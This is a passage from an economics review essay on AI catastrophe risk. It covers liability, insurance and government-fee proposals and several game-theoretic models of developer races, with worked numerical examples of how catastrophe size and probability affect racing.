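The last factor measures how much the precautions that would have prevented this injury would also have lowered the risk of catastrophe, compared with the average for all the injuries. A plaintiff who suffered 1% of the harm would receive $800 million if this factor were average, and $400 million if it were half the average.

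Without that last factor, a developer could save money by preventing embarrassing small accidents while leaving the larger danger unchanged. Weil admits that his scheme might encourage this, so he wants courts to give that factor heavy weight. Courts would have to judge whether a precaution made the system safer or only made it look safer.

Juries would set the probability after hearing experts for both sides. When Filan asks whether juries can do this accurately, Weil answers that they needn't be accurate in each case, because a developer responds to the damages it expects on average. He says errors in both directions cancel out, so the scheme fails only if juries consistently err in one direction. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil disagrees with scholars who see lawsuits as a stopgap until regulators write proper rules. In the interview he argues that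 regulators have a harder task than juries, since they must know what to do about a risk as well as how large it is.

A bigger difficulty is that the scheme needs many near misses. If only one dangerous system in ten caused a near miss before it killed everyone, a court would have to award $800 billion in damages for each near miss to make developers expect to pay $80 billion. Weil accepts this limit, and calculates that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times if there are ten.

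With insurance that stops at $10 billion, 1,000 warnings per catastrophe would cover harms of up to $10 trillion. Covering the $80 quadrillion loss from extinction would take eight million warnings per extinction. Weil's original paper assumes that insurers could cover $1 trillion, which would still require 80,000. The scheme could do a lot about disasters that kill thousands of people, but it would charge for only a small part of the risk of extinction. Weil suggests that governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs, if warnings turn out to be rare.

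American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never based them on harm that might have happened but didn't. Weil thinks legislators are more likely than judges to make this change. He was still promoting the same combination of strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by him.

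#### Soares's apocalypse insurance

Soares proposes "apocalypse insurance", under which a developer that wants to gamble with other people's lives would first have to pay everyone it puts at risk enough to make the gamble worth their while. If it couldn't afford to, it would have to stop. Because the money is paid before any disaster, the scheme is closer to buying permission than to insurance.

The premium for the developer in Weil's example would be $80 billion. That is $10 for each of eight billion people, because a person whose life is valued at $10 million should accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death. The developer expects to make only $50 billion, so it can't afford the premium until it has reduced the risk to about one in 1.6 million.

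At a 1% risk, Jones's figure of $100,000 per person comes to $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output. If the risk exceeds the 14% limit in his model, people may not accept any premium.

Critics object that no company could pay such sums. Soares would agree, since he thinks the developers are taking far more risk than they could ever pay for and should stop. Even a libertarian should accept an unaffordable premium as a reason to stop, because a person who risks other people's property without being able to cover the loss is in effect stealing from them.

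It is harder to say who would set the probability. Insurers price car accidents from millions of past cases, but there are no past human extinctions. Soares suggests large prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices show how likely they think those events are. But anyone who bets on extinction can't collect if they win, so the market would have to pay them in advance, as in Caplan's bet, or trade in smaller disasters that leave the winners alive. Some people would also refuse any price, so a government would have to set one premium for everybody and overrule those who didn't want to sell.

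Soares would let developers borrow against their future success to pay the premium. Extinction would cancel such a loan, as it would a mortgage, but a sensible lender would price in that risk. At a 20% chance of extinction, it would ask for a repayment of 125 instead of 100, which removes the developer's advantage. A developer might also try to pay with a share of the good future it promises to create, which would cost it almost nothing today.

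Soares doesn't expect any country to adopt the idea. He supports a government-enforced international halt to advanced AI development because he thinks the world lacks the institutions to collect the premiums.

#### Trout's government indemnity

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, gives the job of charging developers to a government. The scheme would work as follows.

1. Every developer that trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power must join.
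2. A government agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
3. Experts, including the developers themselves, estimate how likely each disaster is for a model of a given size.
4. The developer pays a fee for each training run, based on those estimates, and the government takes on the risk.
5. The government spends the fees on AI programmes in the public interest, including safety research. Developers choose research projects to support, and the government adds more money to projects with many supporters.

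Suppose the experts think a training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. At $10 million per life, the harm would be $100 billion, so the fee is $100 million. If the developer can convince the experts that it has halved the risk, the fee falls to $50 million.

Trout believes the fee would give developers a clearer signal than Weil's punitive damages. They would know the fee before they began, whereas a court's estimate of a catastrophe that never happened would vary a lot from case to case. A developer that expected to be sued might also spend its money on better lawyers.

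The developers know the most about their systems, but they have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would pay the experts using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. Experts are rewarded for choosing answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If the experts expect 10% of the group to choose "one in a thousand" and 30% do, those who chose it are paid. Under this method, each expert can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, provided that they expect most of the others to be honest.

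Trout would make sure that most of the experts were independent, fine anyone who colluded, and perhaps ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. These measures deal with lying, but honest experts can still all be wrong, and nobody can check their estimates of extinction risk against experience. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

A fee can also discourage the wrong thing. Trout criticises the fees that the US government charged nuclear power stations, which depended on the size of the plant and gave operators no reward for running it safely. Weil makes a similar complaint about taxes on AI, because two AI systems of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, which would have the same fault unless the fee were also adjusted for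 each developer's precautions.

The fees for extinction risk would be very large. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, more than 2,500 AI experts gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event. If a single training run accounted for a thousandth of that risk, the fee would be $4 trillion. Charging it would in effect ban the training run. Trout can reply that safety research funded by the fees would lower later fees, but the first developer charged wouldn't benefit from that.

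Trout notes that governments, just like companies, are judgment-proof against extinction, so the government could not compensate anyone afterward either. A government usually ends up helping the victims of a hurricane or a terrorist attack, which gives it a financial reason to price those risks correctly, but it has no such reason with extinction. Because the part of the fee that covers extinction will never fund compensation, it is really a tax. It can still discourage a dangerous training run, but the officials who set it must want to prevent extinction for its own sake, because charging too little would never hurt their budget.

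## If a rival will build it anyway, does the size of the catastrophe matter?

A government can charge only the developers it governs. If a rival abroad pays no fee and is certain to build, a developer that drops its own project loses its chance at the prize without preventing the catastrophe.

Subtracting the right side of the earlier inequality from the left gives the developer's gain from building instead of staying out:

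s(1 − p)(W − L) − (p − p0)(D + L).

The catastrophe loss D appears only in the second term, where it is multiplied by p − p0, the risk the developer adds. A larger D therefore discourages a developer that adds risk, makes no difference to one that adds none, and encourages one that believes its entry makes the world safer.

Suppose the prize is 100, the loser gets nothing, the developer has a 30% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe if it builds is 20%. The first term is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24. The table shows the gain from building under three beliefs about the risk if this developer doesn't build.

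| Risk if it stays out (p0) | D = 100 | D = 1,000 | D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, so it adds none | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 18%, so it adds two points | 22 | 4 | −16 |
| 25%, so it removes five points | 29 | 74 | 124 |

The developer that adds no risk gains 24 by building, however bad the catastrophe is, so without a treaty it builds. It may still prefer that neither project go ahead. At D = 1,000, building is worth −176 and staying out is worth −200, so a treaty that stopped both projects would leave it 176 better off than building.

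A higher probability of catastrophe still discourages this developer, as it does one without rivals. If the risk is 50% whether or not the developer builds, its gain falls from 24 to 15, and at 90% to 3. The middle reading therefore holds here for the size of the catastrophe but not for its likelihood.

If p0 is 18%, building is no longer worthwhile once D exceeds 1,200. The two-point difference could arise because the rival's system is safer, or because it is just as dangerous but there is a 10% chance that the rival would drop out if the developer did.

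The larger D is, the less added risk a developer will accept, so D is irrelevant only if the developer adds no risk at all. The wealthy founder in Jones's model refused any risk of death above about 1.4%, even for unlimited consumption, which implies that the founder counts death as roughly 70 times as bad as the prize is good. That makes D about 7,000 here, and such a founder would stay out if entering added more than a third of a percentage point to the risk.

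### The belief in safer hands

A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% if it stays out and 20% if it builds gains 74 by building when D is 1,000. The prize accounts for 24 of that, and the other 50 is the reduction in the developer's own expected loss, which would remain even if the prize were worth nothing. Doubling D to 2,000 raises the gain to 124. If AI were twice as dangerous whoever built it, with risks of 50% and 40%, the gain at D = 1,000 would rise from 74 to 118.

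This is the most defensible form of the strong reading. The developer can fear extinction more than anyone and build for that reason. It needn't be indifferent to death or hope that a catastrophe will cancel its debts.

But the belief requires more than it seems to, because the developer may still lose the race. Suppose the developer has a 30% chance of winning, only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe, and the rival's system carries a 25% risk. If the developer's own system carries a 20% risk, entering the race lowers the overall risk only from 25% to 23.5%. To lower it to 20%, the developer's system must carry a risk of about 8%, a third of the rival's.

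Competition may also make the rival hurry. If cutting corners raised the risk of the rival's system from 25% to 28%, the developer's system would need a risk of about 1% to keep the overall risk at 20%. If the rival's risk rose above 36%, the developer's entry would make the world more dangerous even if its own system were perfectly safe.

Two rivals can also hold this belief about each other. The overall risk is then an average of their two systems' risks. It can't be lower than both, so at least one developer is wrong. Each still sees a gain of 74 and builds.

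Even a developer that is right about its own safety may have a better option than building. At D = 1,000, staying out is worth −250 and building is worth −176. But if the developer could lower the rival's risk from 25% to 15% by giving away its safety research, staying out would be worth −150. Believing that it is safer than its rival therefore justifies building only if the developer can't do better by staying out and making the rival safer.

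### Tan's preemption model

Tan turns the case in which D drops out into a model of timing. Two players, which he describes as sovereign states, are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its value V tends to rise over time but moves unpredictably, like a share price. Waiting makes deployment safer because the players use the time for safety research, which removes less and less risk as it goes on.

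The game ends when one player deploys. That player, the leader, pays a cost c. If the system is safe, the leader keeps most of V and the other player, the follower, gets a share k. If it isn't safe, both lose D. Using p for the risk at the moment of deployment, the payoffs are:

- leader: (1 − p)(1 − k)V − pD − c
- follower: (1 − p)kV − pD

In a preemption game, each player waits only while following is at least as good as leading. Once leading is better, each wants to move just before the other. The critical value of V is therefore the one at which the two payoffs are equal. Since both contain −pD, that term cancels, leaving

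V = c / [(1 − p)(1 − 2k)].

Tan then compares deployment with nobody deploying. The leader's payoff is above zero only if V exceeds (c + pD) / [(1 − p)(1 − k)]. The suicide region is the range between the earlier threshold and this one, where players deploy at an expected loss. For deployment to benefit the two players together, V has to exceed (c + 2pD) / (1 − p), since they would lose 2D between them in a catastrophe.

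With a cost of 16, a risk of 20% and nothing for the follower, the thresholds are as follows.

| Value of V at which | D = 100 | D = 1,000 | D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| players deploy | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| deployment pays for the leader | 45 | 270 | 520 |
| deployment pays for both together | 70 | 520 | 1,020 |

A larger loss from catastrophe, D, doesn't change when players deploy. The value V reaches 20 on the same date whether D is 100 or 2,000. But with a larger D, V has to rise further after that date before deployment is worth the risk. Tan is right that this gap widens, although in his proof he subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order and loses a minus sign.

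Tan's main result therefore supports the middle reading. It also supports the weak reading, because the leader ignores the follower's losses. He writes that higher catastrophic risk fails to deter the race, which is true of D but not of p. If p rises from 20% to 50%, the players wait until V reaches 32, and if p rises to 90%, they wait until V reaches 160.

Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive, so p0 is close to zero and D stays in the calculation. With the same cost and risk, a first strike would have to be worth 270 at D = 1,000 and 520 at D = 2,000. More destructive weapons therefore make both sides more cautious, whereas a developer in Tan's race who holds back could still be killed by a rival's system.

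#### Would a smaller disaster change their minds?

Tan predicts that limited AI disasters, or "warning shots", would do little by themselves to make developers cooperate, because the players would only raise their estimates of D, which doesn't affect when they deploy. Many people expect the opposite, that such a disaster would frighten developers into cooperating. Tan's examples include a trading program that sets off a financial collapse, a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid, and terrorists who use AI to make a new pathogen.

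This is too pessimistic even by his own formula, because a serious accident would probably also convince the players that p is higher than they thought, and a higher p makes them wait longer. The effect could be modest, as in the rise from 20 to 32, and it would weaken as V kept growing.

A warning shot could also speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer. In the example, a player that puts the risk at 20% for its own system and 25% for the rival's will deploy once the system is worth 13.75, instead of 20, when D is 100. If D exceeds 320, it would deploy even a system with no commercial value to stop the rival from going first. Tan calls the extra incentive, (p0 − p)D, the "saviour premium". He thinks it helps explain why Amodei, Musk and Altman have each argued that their own company should be at the frontier.

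### Tan's remedies

Because D cancels when both players bear it equally, Tan looks for a cost that falls only on the leader. He proposes that an authority require a large deposit before anyone deploys, held in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A player that deploys without an independent safety certificate loses the deposit, even if nothing goes wrong. Like Soares's premium and Trout's fee, the deposit is paid in advance because nobody could collect it after extinction.

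He calculates that the deposit should be 2D, twice the loss that one player would suffer. In the example, a deposit of 2,000 would raise the deployment threshold from 20 to 520, the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players combined.

But Tan's formula multiplies the deposit by p, as if the leader lost it only when the system proved unsafe. If the unsafe system has killed everyone, losing the deposit makes no difference to the leader, which is the problem the deposit was meant to solve. Under the rule Tan describes in words, a leader who deploys without a certificate always loses the deposit, so a deposit of 2pD, or 400, would have the same effect.

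A still smaller deposit could stop a particular race. In the example, leading is worth 64 more than following if V is 100, so a guaranteed loss of more than 64 would make each player prefer to follow, whatever the value of D. The authority must be able to collect from both players, though, because a deposit that binds only one leaves the other free to deploy. That is a serious problem for sovereign states, which have no government above them.

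Tan admits that nobody could post 2D if D is the end of the world, and he expects liability to work best against disasters that people survive. For private companies, 2D would also be far less than the full harm, because it counts only the two players' losses.

His other main remedy is to share the prize. If the follower gets half of V, leading has no advantage and the threshold becomes infinite. To raise the threshold to the level that is best for both players, the follower's share has to be pD / (c + 2pD). That share is 36% at D = 100, 48% at D = 1,000 and 49% at D = 2,000.

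Tan suggests a "windfall clause", a binding promise to share exceptionally large profits from AI. But he also assumes that the winner dominates everyone else, and a winner that powerful could refuse to pay. If the prize is ordinary commercial profit, a court could enforce the promise, but the follower would probably get a reasonable share of the market without it.

Tan also considers monitoring. If a player can see that its rival is years from being able to deploy, it can wait until deployment is worthwhile. But if it sees that the rival is almost ready, it may rush out an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

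### Is the rival really certain to build?

Tan's threshold compares leading with following, so it leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which both players would prefer within the suicide region. With V at 100 and D at 1,000, leading is worth −136, following −200 and no deployment 0. A player therefore does better by deploying only if it thinks there is more than a 68% chance that its rival would otherwise deploy. The required probability rises to 84% at D = 2,000 and almost 97% at D = 10,000, so the size of the catastrophe matters when a player is unsure whether its rival will deploy.

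Some of that doubt depends on what the developer does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no actor is guaranteed to race and that racing makes opponents more likely to join in. An opponent that sees a competitor speeding up may conclude that it has to keep up, or that mutual restraint was never possible. In the first example, suppose the rival is certain to build if the developer does, but only 50% likely to build otherwise. Then p0 is 10%, and building is no longer worthwhile once D exceeds 240.

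The two philosophers decline to say what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race regardless. Racing is still better in that case under their illustrative payoffs, since a country gets 1 if both race and 0 if only its opponent does. They add that these payoffs don't fully capture how much worse extinction may be than defeat. So they disagree with the fine print argument mainly about whether such opponents exist.

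In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show how much the answer depends on what rivals believe about each other. In their model, each firm thinks the other might be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If the firms have little trust in each other, both race until disaster is certain, even when both are rational and would have stopped together.

Slowing down can benefit a firm even if its rival never slows. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose technology becomes dangerous only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms care only about profits, and a disaster ends profits for both.

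A leader that slows to the pace of safety research avoids the danger until its rival catches up, but its profits grow more slowly in the meantime. If profits grow at a rate α at full speed, and safety research advances at a fraction g of that speed, slowing reduces that growth rate by (1 − g)α. The leader does better by slowing, at least briefly, if the hazard from racing (the average rate of disaster over the whole race) is greater than that reduction.

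In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2 and g is a half, so the hazard has to exceed 1 for the leader to do better by slowing down. The hazard is 0.9, so the leader earns slightly more by racing at once (0.3448) than by slowing until the rival catches up (0.3396), a difference of about 1.5%. A somewhat higher hazard would reverse the choice without any promise from the rival. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier still if they also cared about the losses a disaster imposes on society.

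### How much risk does one more developer add?

In Tan's basic model, the catastrophe is equally likely whichever player deploys, and the game then ends. This suits a race in which the first system decides the outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the dangers are more likely to continue after that. A later, more powerful AGI might be unsafe even if the first was safe, or somebody might misuse a system that its developer had made safe. Each further developer then adds some risk, so D no longer cancels.

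Tan's assumption about safety research gives another reason for p to exceed p0, because a rival with no competition can spend longer on safety research before it builds. Suppose research lowers the risk to 20% after eight years and 16.4% after nine, which fits the shape of the curve Tan uses. If the developer's withdrawal gave the rival one more year, the rival would still build, but its system would be safer. The developer would therefore add 3.6 percentage points of risk by building, and building would no longer be worthwhile once D exceeded about 670.

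How much risk a developer adds may also depend on its position in the race. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. A laggard adds no risk, and so can ignore D, as long as it stays behind and its presence doesn't push the leader to go faster. The leader can't ignore D, because slowing down would reduce the danger. The excuse that somebody else will build it anyway is therefore strongest for the developer least likely to win.

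*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead divides the danger equally among the developers. Its main illustration has three developers and a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 25% chance of surviving all three implies a 63% chance of surviving each one, since 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.25. If one developer withdrew and the other two carried on at the same speed, the chance of survival would be 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%. The withdrawal would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 15 percentage points but still leave it at about 60%.

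Gan's developers choose how fast to go rather than whether to take part, but the same division roughly shows how much D would matter to a developer deciding whether to enter. With a one-in-three chance of a prize of 100, it would stay out if D were above about 57. If the total risk were 25%, its entry would add about 7.5 percentage points, and it would stay out if D were above about 330. A developer that values its owners' lives at several times the prize would stay out in either case, even though its rivals were certain to continue. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show how far the argument depends on treating one developer's contribution to the risk as zero.

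### What does second place get?

Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, because the winner's AI would quickly dominate research, industry and war. D cancels even without this assumption, because −pD still appears in both payoffs. If the follower gets 40% of V, the deployment threshold still doesn't depend on D, but it rises from 20 to 100 because leading has less of an advantage. At D = 1,000, the suicide region runs from 100 to 450 instead of from 20 to 270.

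Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that coming first would bring complete dominance. A small lead may not be enough, since a system that would overwhelm today's technology might have little advantage over a slightly less advanced competitor. Large leads are hard to keep when rivals can steal a model or train their own on its answers. A country that feared defeat might also sabotage the leader's data centres. If AI improved itself fast enough to create an enormous lead, the leader would be more likely to lose control of it, and then no country would dominate. They don't consider these reasons conclusive.

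The Lowy Institute article assumes the opposite, that losing is worse than getting nothing. It argues that states will race even when the probability of catastrophe is high, because they consider defeat and the loss of sovereignty worse.

In the gain formula, this belief makes L negative. If a developer values losing the race at −500 instead of 0, the advantage of winning over losing rises from 100 to 600. Extinction also becomes a smaller loss compared with losing the race, because losing would already leave the developer badly off. In the example where the developer adds two points of risk, building stops being worthwhile only when D exceeds 7,700, compared with 1,200 when losing was worth nothing.

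## What happens when many firms compete?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Teams can improve their chances of winning by skimping on safety, and only the winner's precautions determine whether disaster follows. In later models, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and a losing firm's system can also cause the catastrophe. Later models also estimate how much faster competing firms go than they would under a common rule.

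### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a fixed budget between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but it has less left for safety, so it is more likely to cause a catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives goes up.

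An invented example, simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. A firm that spends its whole budget on speed builds a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone. Moving money to safety reduces that risk proportionally, so an even split gives a 25% risk. The first firm to reach AGI gets a prize of 100 if its system is safe, and the others get nothing. Each firm counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and discounts the future at 5% a year. If the whole industry spent everything on speed, it would have roughly a 20% chance of reaching AGI each year. The table shows the split between speed and safety at which no firm gains by changing its own.

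| Number of firms | Share spent on speed | Risk when AGI arrives | What AGI's arrival is worth to each firm | Risk if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 15.5% | 69 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 45% | 22.4% | 16 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 53% | 26.3% | −8 | 26.7% |
| 5 | 54% | 27.2% | −13 | 27.7% |

A firm without rivals hurries only because it wants the prize sooner. Competition gives it a second reason to hurry, because a rival might otherwise win the prize, and this becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows.

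The fourth column shows each firm's expected payoff, averaged over winning, losing and catastrophe. It reaches zero at three firms, which is the critical number in this example. With four firms, each has one chance in four of winning, so its expected prize is about 18, but its expected loss from catastrophe is about 26. Each firm races anyway, because dropping out would forfeit the expected prize and only slightly delay the expected loss. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number in their own model, above which firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

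Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in the paper's model, but they lower the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raise it when there are more. The example suggests why. One or two firms look forward to AGI, which is partly why they spend on speed. Bigger budgets bring AGI sooner anyway, so these firms can move some of the money to safety. Four or five firms would rather AGI came later, and they spend on safety partly because doing so delays it. When every firm has a bigger budget, one firm's restraint delays AGI by less, so each holds back less. A government that limits access to computing power would therefore make a race among many firms safer, but it could make a race between two firms slower and more dangerous.

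If three firms in the example each count the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, they cut the share they spend on speed from 50% to under 10%, and the risk falls from 25% to about 5%. As the weak reading would predict, they go slower because each firm's safety spending lowers the risk from its own system. But AGI's arrival is now worth −16 to each firm instead of 0. The critical number in the example, 2 + W/D, falls from 3 to 2.1 as D rises. As in Tan's model, a larger D means that more races go ahead at an expected loss, but here it also slows them down.

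In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams also take more care the worse they consider a disaster to be compared with a rival's victory. The model's term for this comparison is "enmity", a concept that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) borrows.

### Mergers, promises and public projects

Mergers lower the risk in these models by reducing the number of rivals. In the example, merging five firms into two lowers the risk from 27% to 22%, a much bigger change than doubling or halving any firm's budget would produce. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, since a small group would put some of the extra money into safety.

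A firm can also gain by promising to go slower, if its rivals believe it. Suppose one of the two firms in the example commits to spending 40% on speed instead of 45%. Its rival then has less to fear from losing time and cuts its own share to just under 44%. The firm that made the promise ends up slightly better off, with 10.8 instead of 10.6 after discounting. If it had promised 30%, the rival would have slowed to 42%, but the firm would have given up too much of its chance of winning and ended with 10.0. Both firms would do much better with a binding agreement to spend 23% each, which would halve the risk to 11% and leave each with 15.7.

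Bueno de Mesquita concludes that companies that ask governments to regulate them may be acting in their own interest, because a rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to cut corners.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public AI project can make the race safer, even though it adds a competitor, if the government puts safety ahead of speed, because the project offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more cautious. That benefit depends on the project staying cautious, since it would count as one more firm in the table if its managers came under pressure to win.

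Competition can also make firms too slow to launch. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that some firms hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. This reason for waiting is strongest when failures are survivable. If a rival's failure would kill everyone, a firm that waited would learn of the danger too late to benefit.

### A contest in which two rivals are the worst case

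A year before the joint paper, Polborn (2025) found instead, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, that two competitors are more dangerous than one, but that adding more makes them all more careful.

In his model, each player decides how much freedom to give its technology. For AI, this could mean how much a system may do on its own. More freedom makes the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown level it causes a catastrophe that strikes everyone. The system with the most freedom determines the risk, even if its owner would have lost the contest. If there is no catastrophe, a player's chance of winning is

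xᵅ / (sum of xᵅ over all players),

where x is the freedom it allows. The exponent α measures how much a small advantage counts. At α = 3, a player that allows twice as much freedom as its only rival is eight times as likely to win.

A player whose system is more restricted than a rival's can loosen the restrictions without adding risk, because the rival's system already determines the risk. Every player therefore ends up giving its system the same freedom, and the player who fears catastrophe least relative to the prize determines how much. If one firm counts extinction as ten times as bad as the prize is good and a second firm counts it as a thousand times as bad, the risk is the same as if both counted it as ten times as bad. The second firm's greater fear doesn't change what that firm does, which fits the middle reading.

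The middle reading also holds if all the players have already removed every restriction. None of them can then lower the risk alone, so nobody has a reason to change, however large D is. But a more careful equilibrium may exist as well. If the risk rises in proportion to freedom, Polborn's formula for the risk in the safest equilibrium, rewritten with W and D, is

p = α(N − 1) / [α(N − 1) + N(1 + N × D/W)],

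where N is the number of players. The formula checks only whether a player would gain from allowing slightly more freedom. With more than two players, a large increase may pay when a small one doesn't. The table allows for this, which raises the risk for five players from 4.5% to 4.7% at α = 3 and from 32% to 38% at α = 30, when D is ten times the prize.

| Players and α | Risk when D is 10 times the prize | Risk when D is 100 times the prize |
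|---|---|---|
| Two players, α = 3 | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Five players, α = 3 | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Two players, α = 30 | 42% | 6.9% |
| Five players, α = 30 | 38% | 6.1% |

In this equilibrium, a larger D makes the players restrict their technology more, which supports the weak reading. They also restrict it more when it is more dangerous. If every level of freedom became twice as risky, the players would allow half as much freedom, and the overall risk would stay the same. Polborn notes that if the players moved in turn instead of all at once, only the safest equilibrium would remain.

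But competition can be so fierce that no careful equilibrium exists. Suppose two players compete at α = 30, and a completely unrestricted system has a 20% chance of killing everyone. They remove every restriction unless D is at least about 30 times the prize, so doubling or tripling a smaller D may change nothing.

Polborn compares this problem to one in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of that, but he later set a limit of about three in a million. If the bomb were certain to bring victory, that limit implies he considered the end of the world more than 300,000 times as bad as victory was good. By Polborn's formula, two players as cautious as Compton, competing at α = 30,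 would accept a risk of about 22 in a million, roughly seven times his limit.

Polborn gets a different result for larger numbers of players because a player in his contest can cause the catastrophe without winning. As rivals join, a little extra freedom is less likely to decide the winner, but it can still kill the player who allowed it. In the example with speed and safety budgets, a firm's carelessness does harm only if that firm wins, so adding rivals makes the firm less likely both to win and to be killed by its own carelessness. Which assumption is better depends on whether AI systems are dangerous only once they win the race, or also when they belong to companies that are behind.

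### Measuring the incentive to race

Gan looks at the period between the first AI that can do the work of a machine-learning engineer and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a lab that goes slower knows more about safety by the time it reaches each dangerous stage.

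Gan measures danger by its hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe might occur, and asks how much total hazard another month of delay would remove. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it removes at least

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the lab's monthly discount rate, N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of the industry's total value. In Gan's main calculation, the three terms are as follows:

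| Reason to go faster | Term | Size, in percentage points of hazard a month |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience for the profits | r | 0.25 |
| Ignoring the danger to the other labs | (N − 1)r | 0.5 |
| Hope of beating the other labs to the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |

Together they come to about 8.3, so a racing lab refuses any delay that would reduce the hazard by less than that. If one rule set the same pace for every lab, none could get ahead, and each would count the danger to all of them. Impatience would be their only remaining reason to avoid delay, so they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25.

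Most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan keeps the three labs and 75% risk from his main illustration and takes an 18-month period from the AI Futures Project's scenario. He assumes that each lab spends half its computing power on capability research and that the prize is worth half the industry's value. He then chooses κ so that labs would want to race at that speed. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The 7.5 is therefore how strong the contest would have to be to explain the assumed speed, and nobody has measured its actual strength.

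Gan then removes the reasons for racing one at a time.

| What the labs do | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race for the prize, but count the danger their own research adds for everyone in the industry | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Choose separately, with no prize for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
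| Follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points if it is done first, but only 27 if the labs already count the danger to one another. The contest and the labs' neglect of that danger strengthen each other as reasons for racing, so there is no single correct way to divide the reduction between them. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the reduction to the contest. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share drops to 44%, and neglect of the danger to other labs accounts for more than half. The weak reading describes this neglect, though Gan's figures cover only the labs' losses, not everyone else's.

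#### How the labs respond to a larger loss

In Gan's model, labs slow down when they have more to lose. The main calculation assumes that the prize is worth three times the business each lab would keep if it lost the contest. A catastrophe would destroy that business. If that business were worth as much as the prize, the labs would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 8.4%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If it were worth only a ninth of the prize, they would use all the computing power not reserved for safety on capability research, and the risk would rise to 81%. Gan counts only business losses, so the owners' fear of death would slow the labs further.

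The model could support the strong reading only if delay did little or nothing to improve safety. Delay gives safety researchers more time, but it also prolongs people's exposure to a dangerous system that nobody yet knows how to control. When labs race, a month's delay removes 10.8 percentage points of hazard through better safety knowledge and adds 2.6 through longer exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, only the added exposure would remain, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule. Fear of catastrophe would then be a reason to get through the dangerous period quickly.

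#### More labs, and one lab that slows down

With two labs instead of three, each spends only 11% on capability and the risk is 53%. With four or five, they spend as much as they can and the risk is 81%. Gan assumes here that the number of labs doesn't change how dangerous the industry as a whole is at a given speed. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, which is closer to Polborn's result. The total risk still rises with each added lab, up to five, the most Gan tests.

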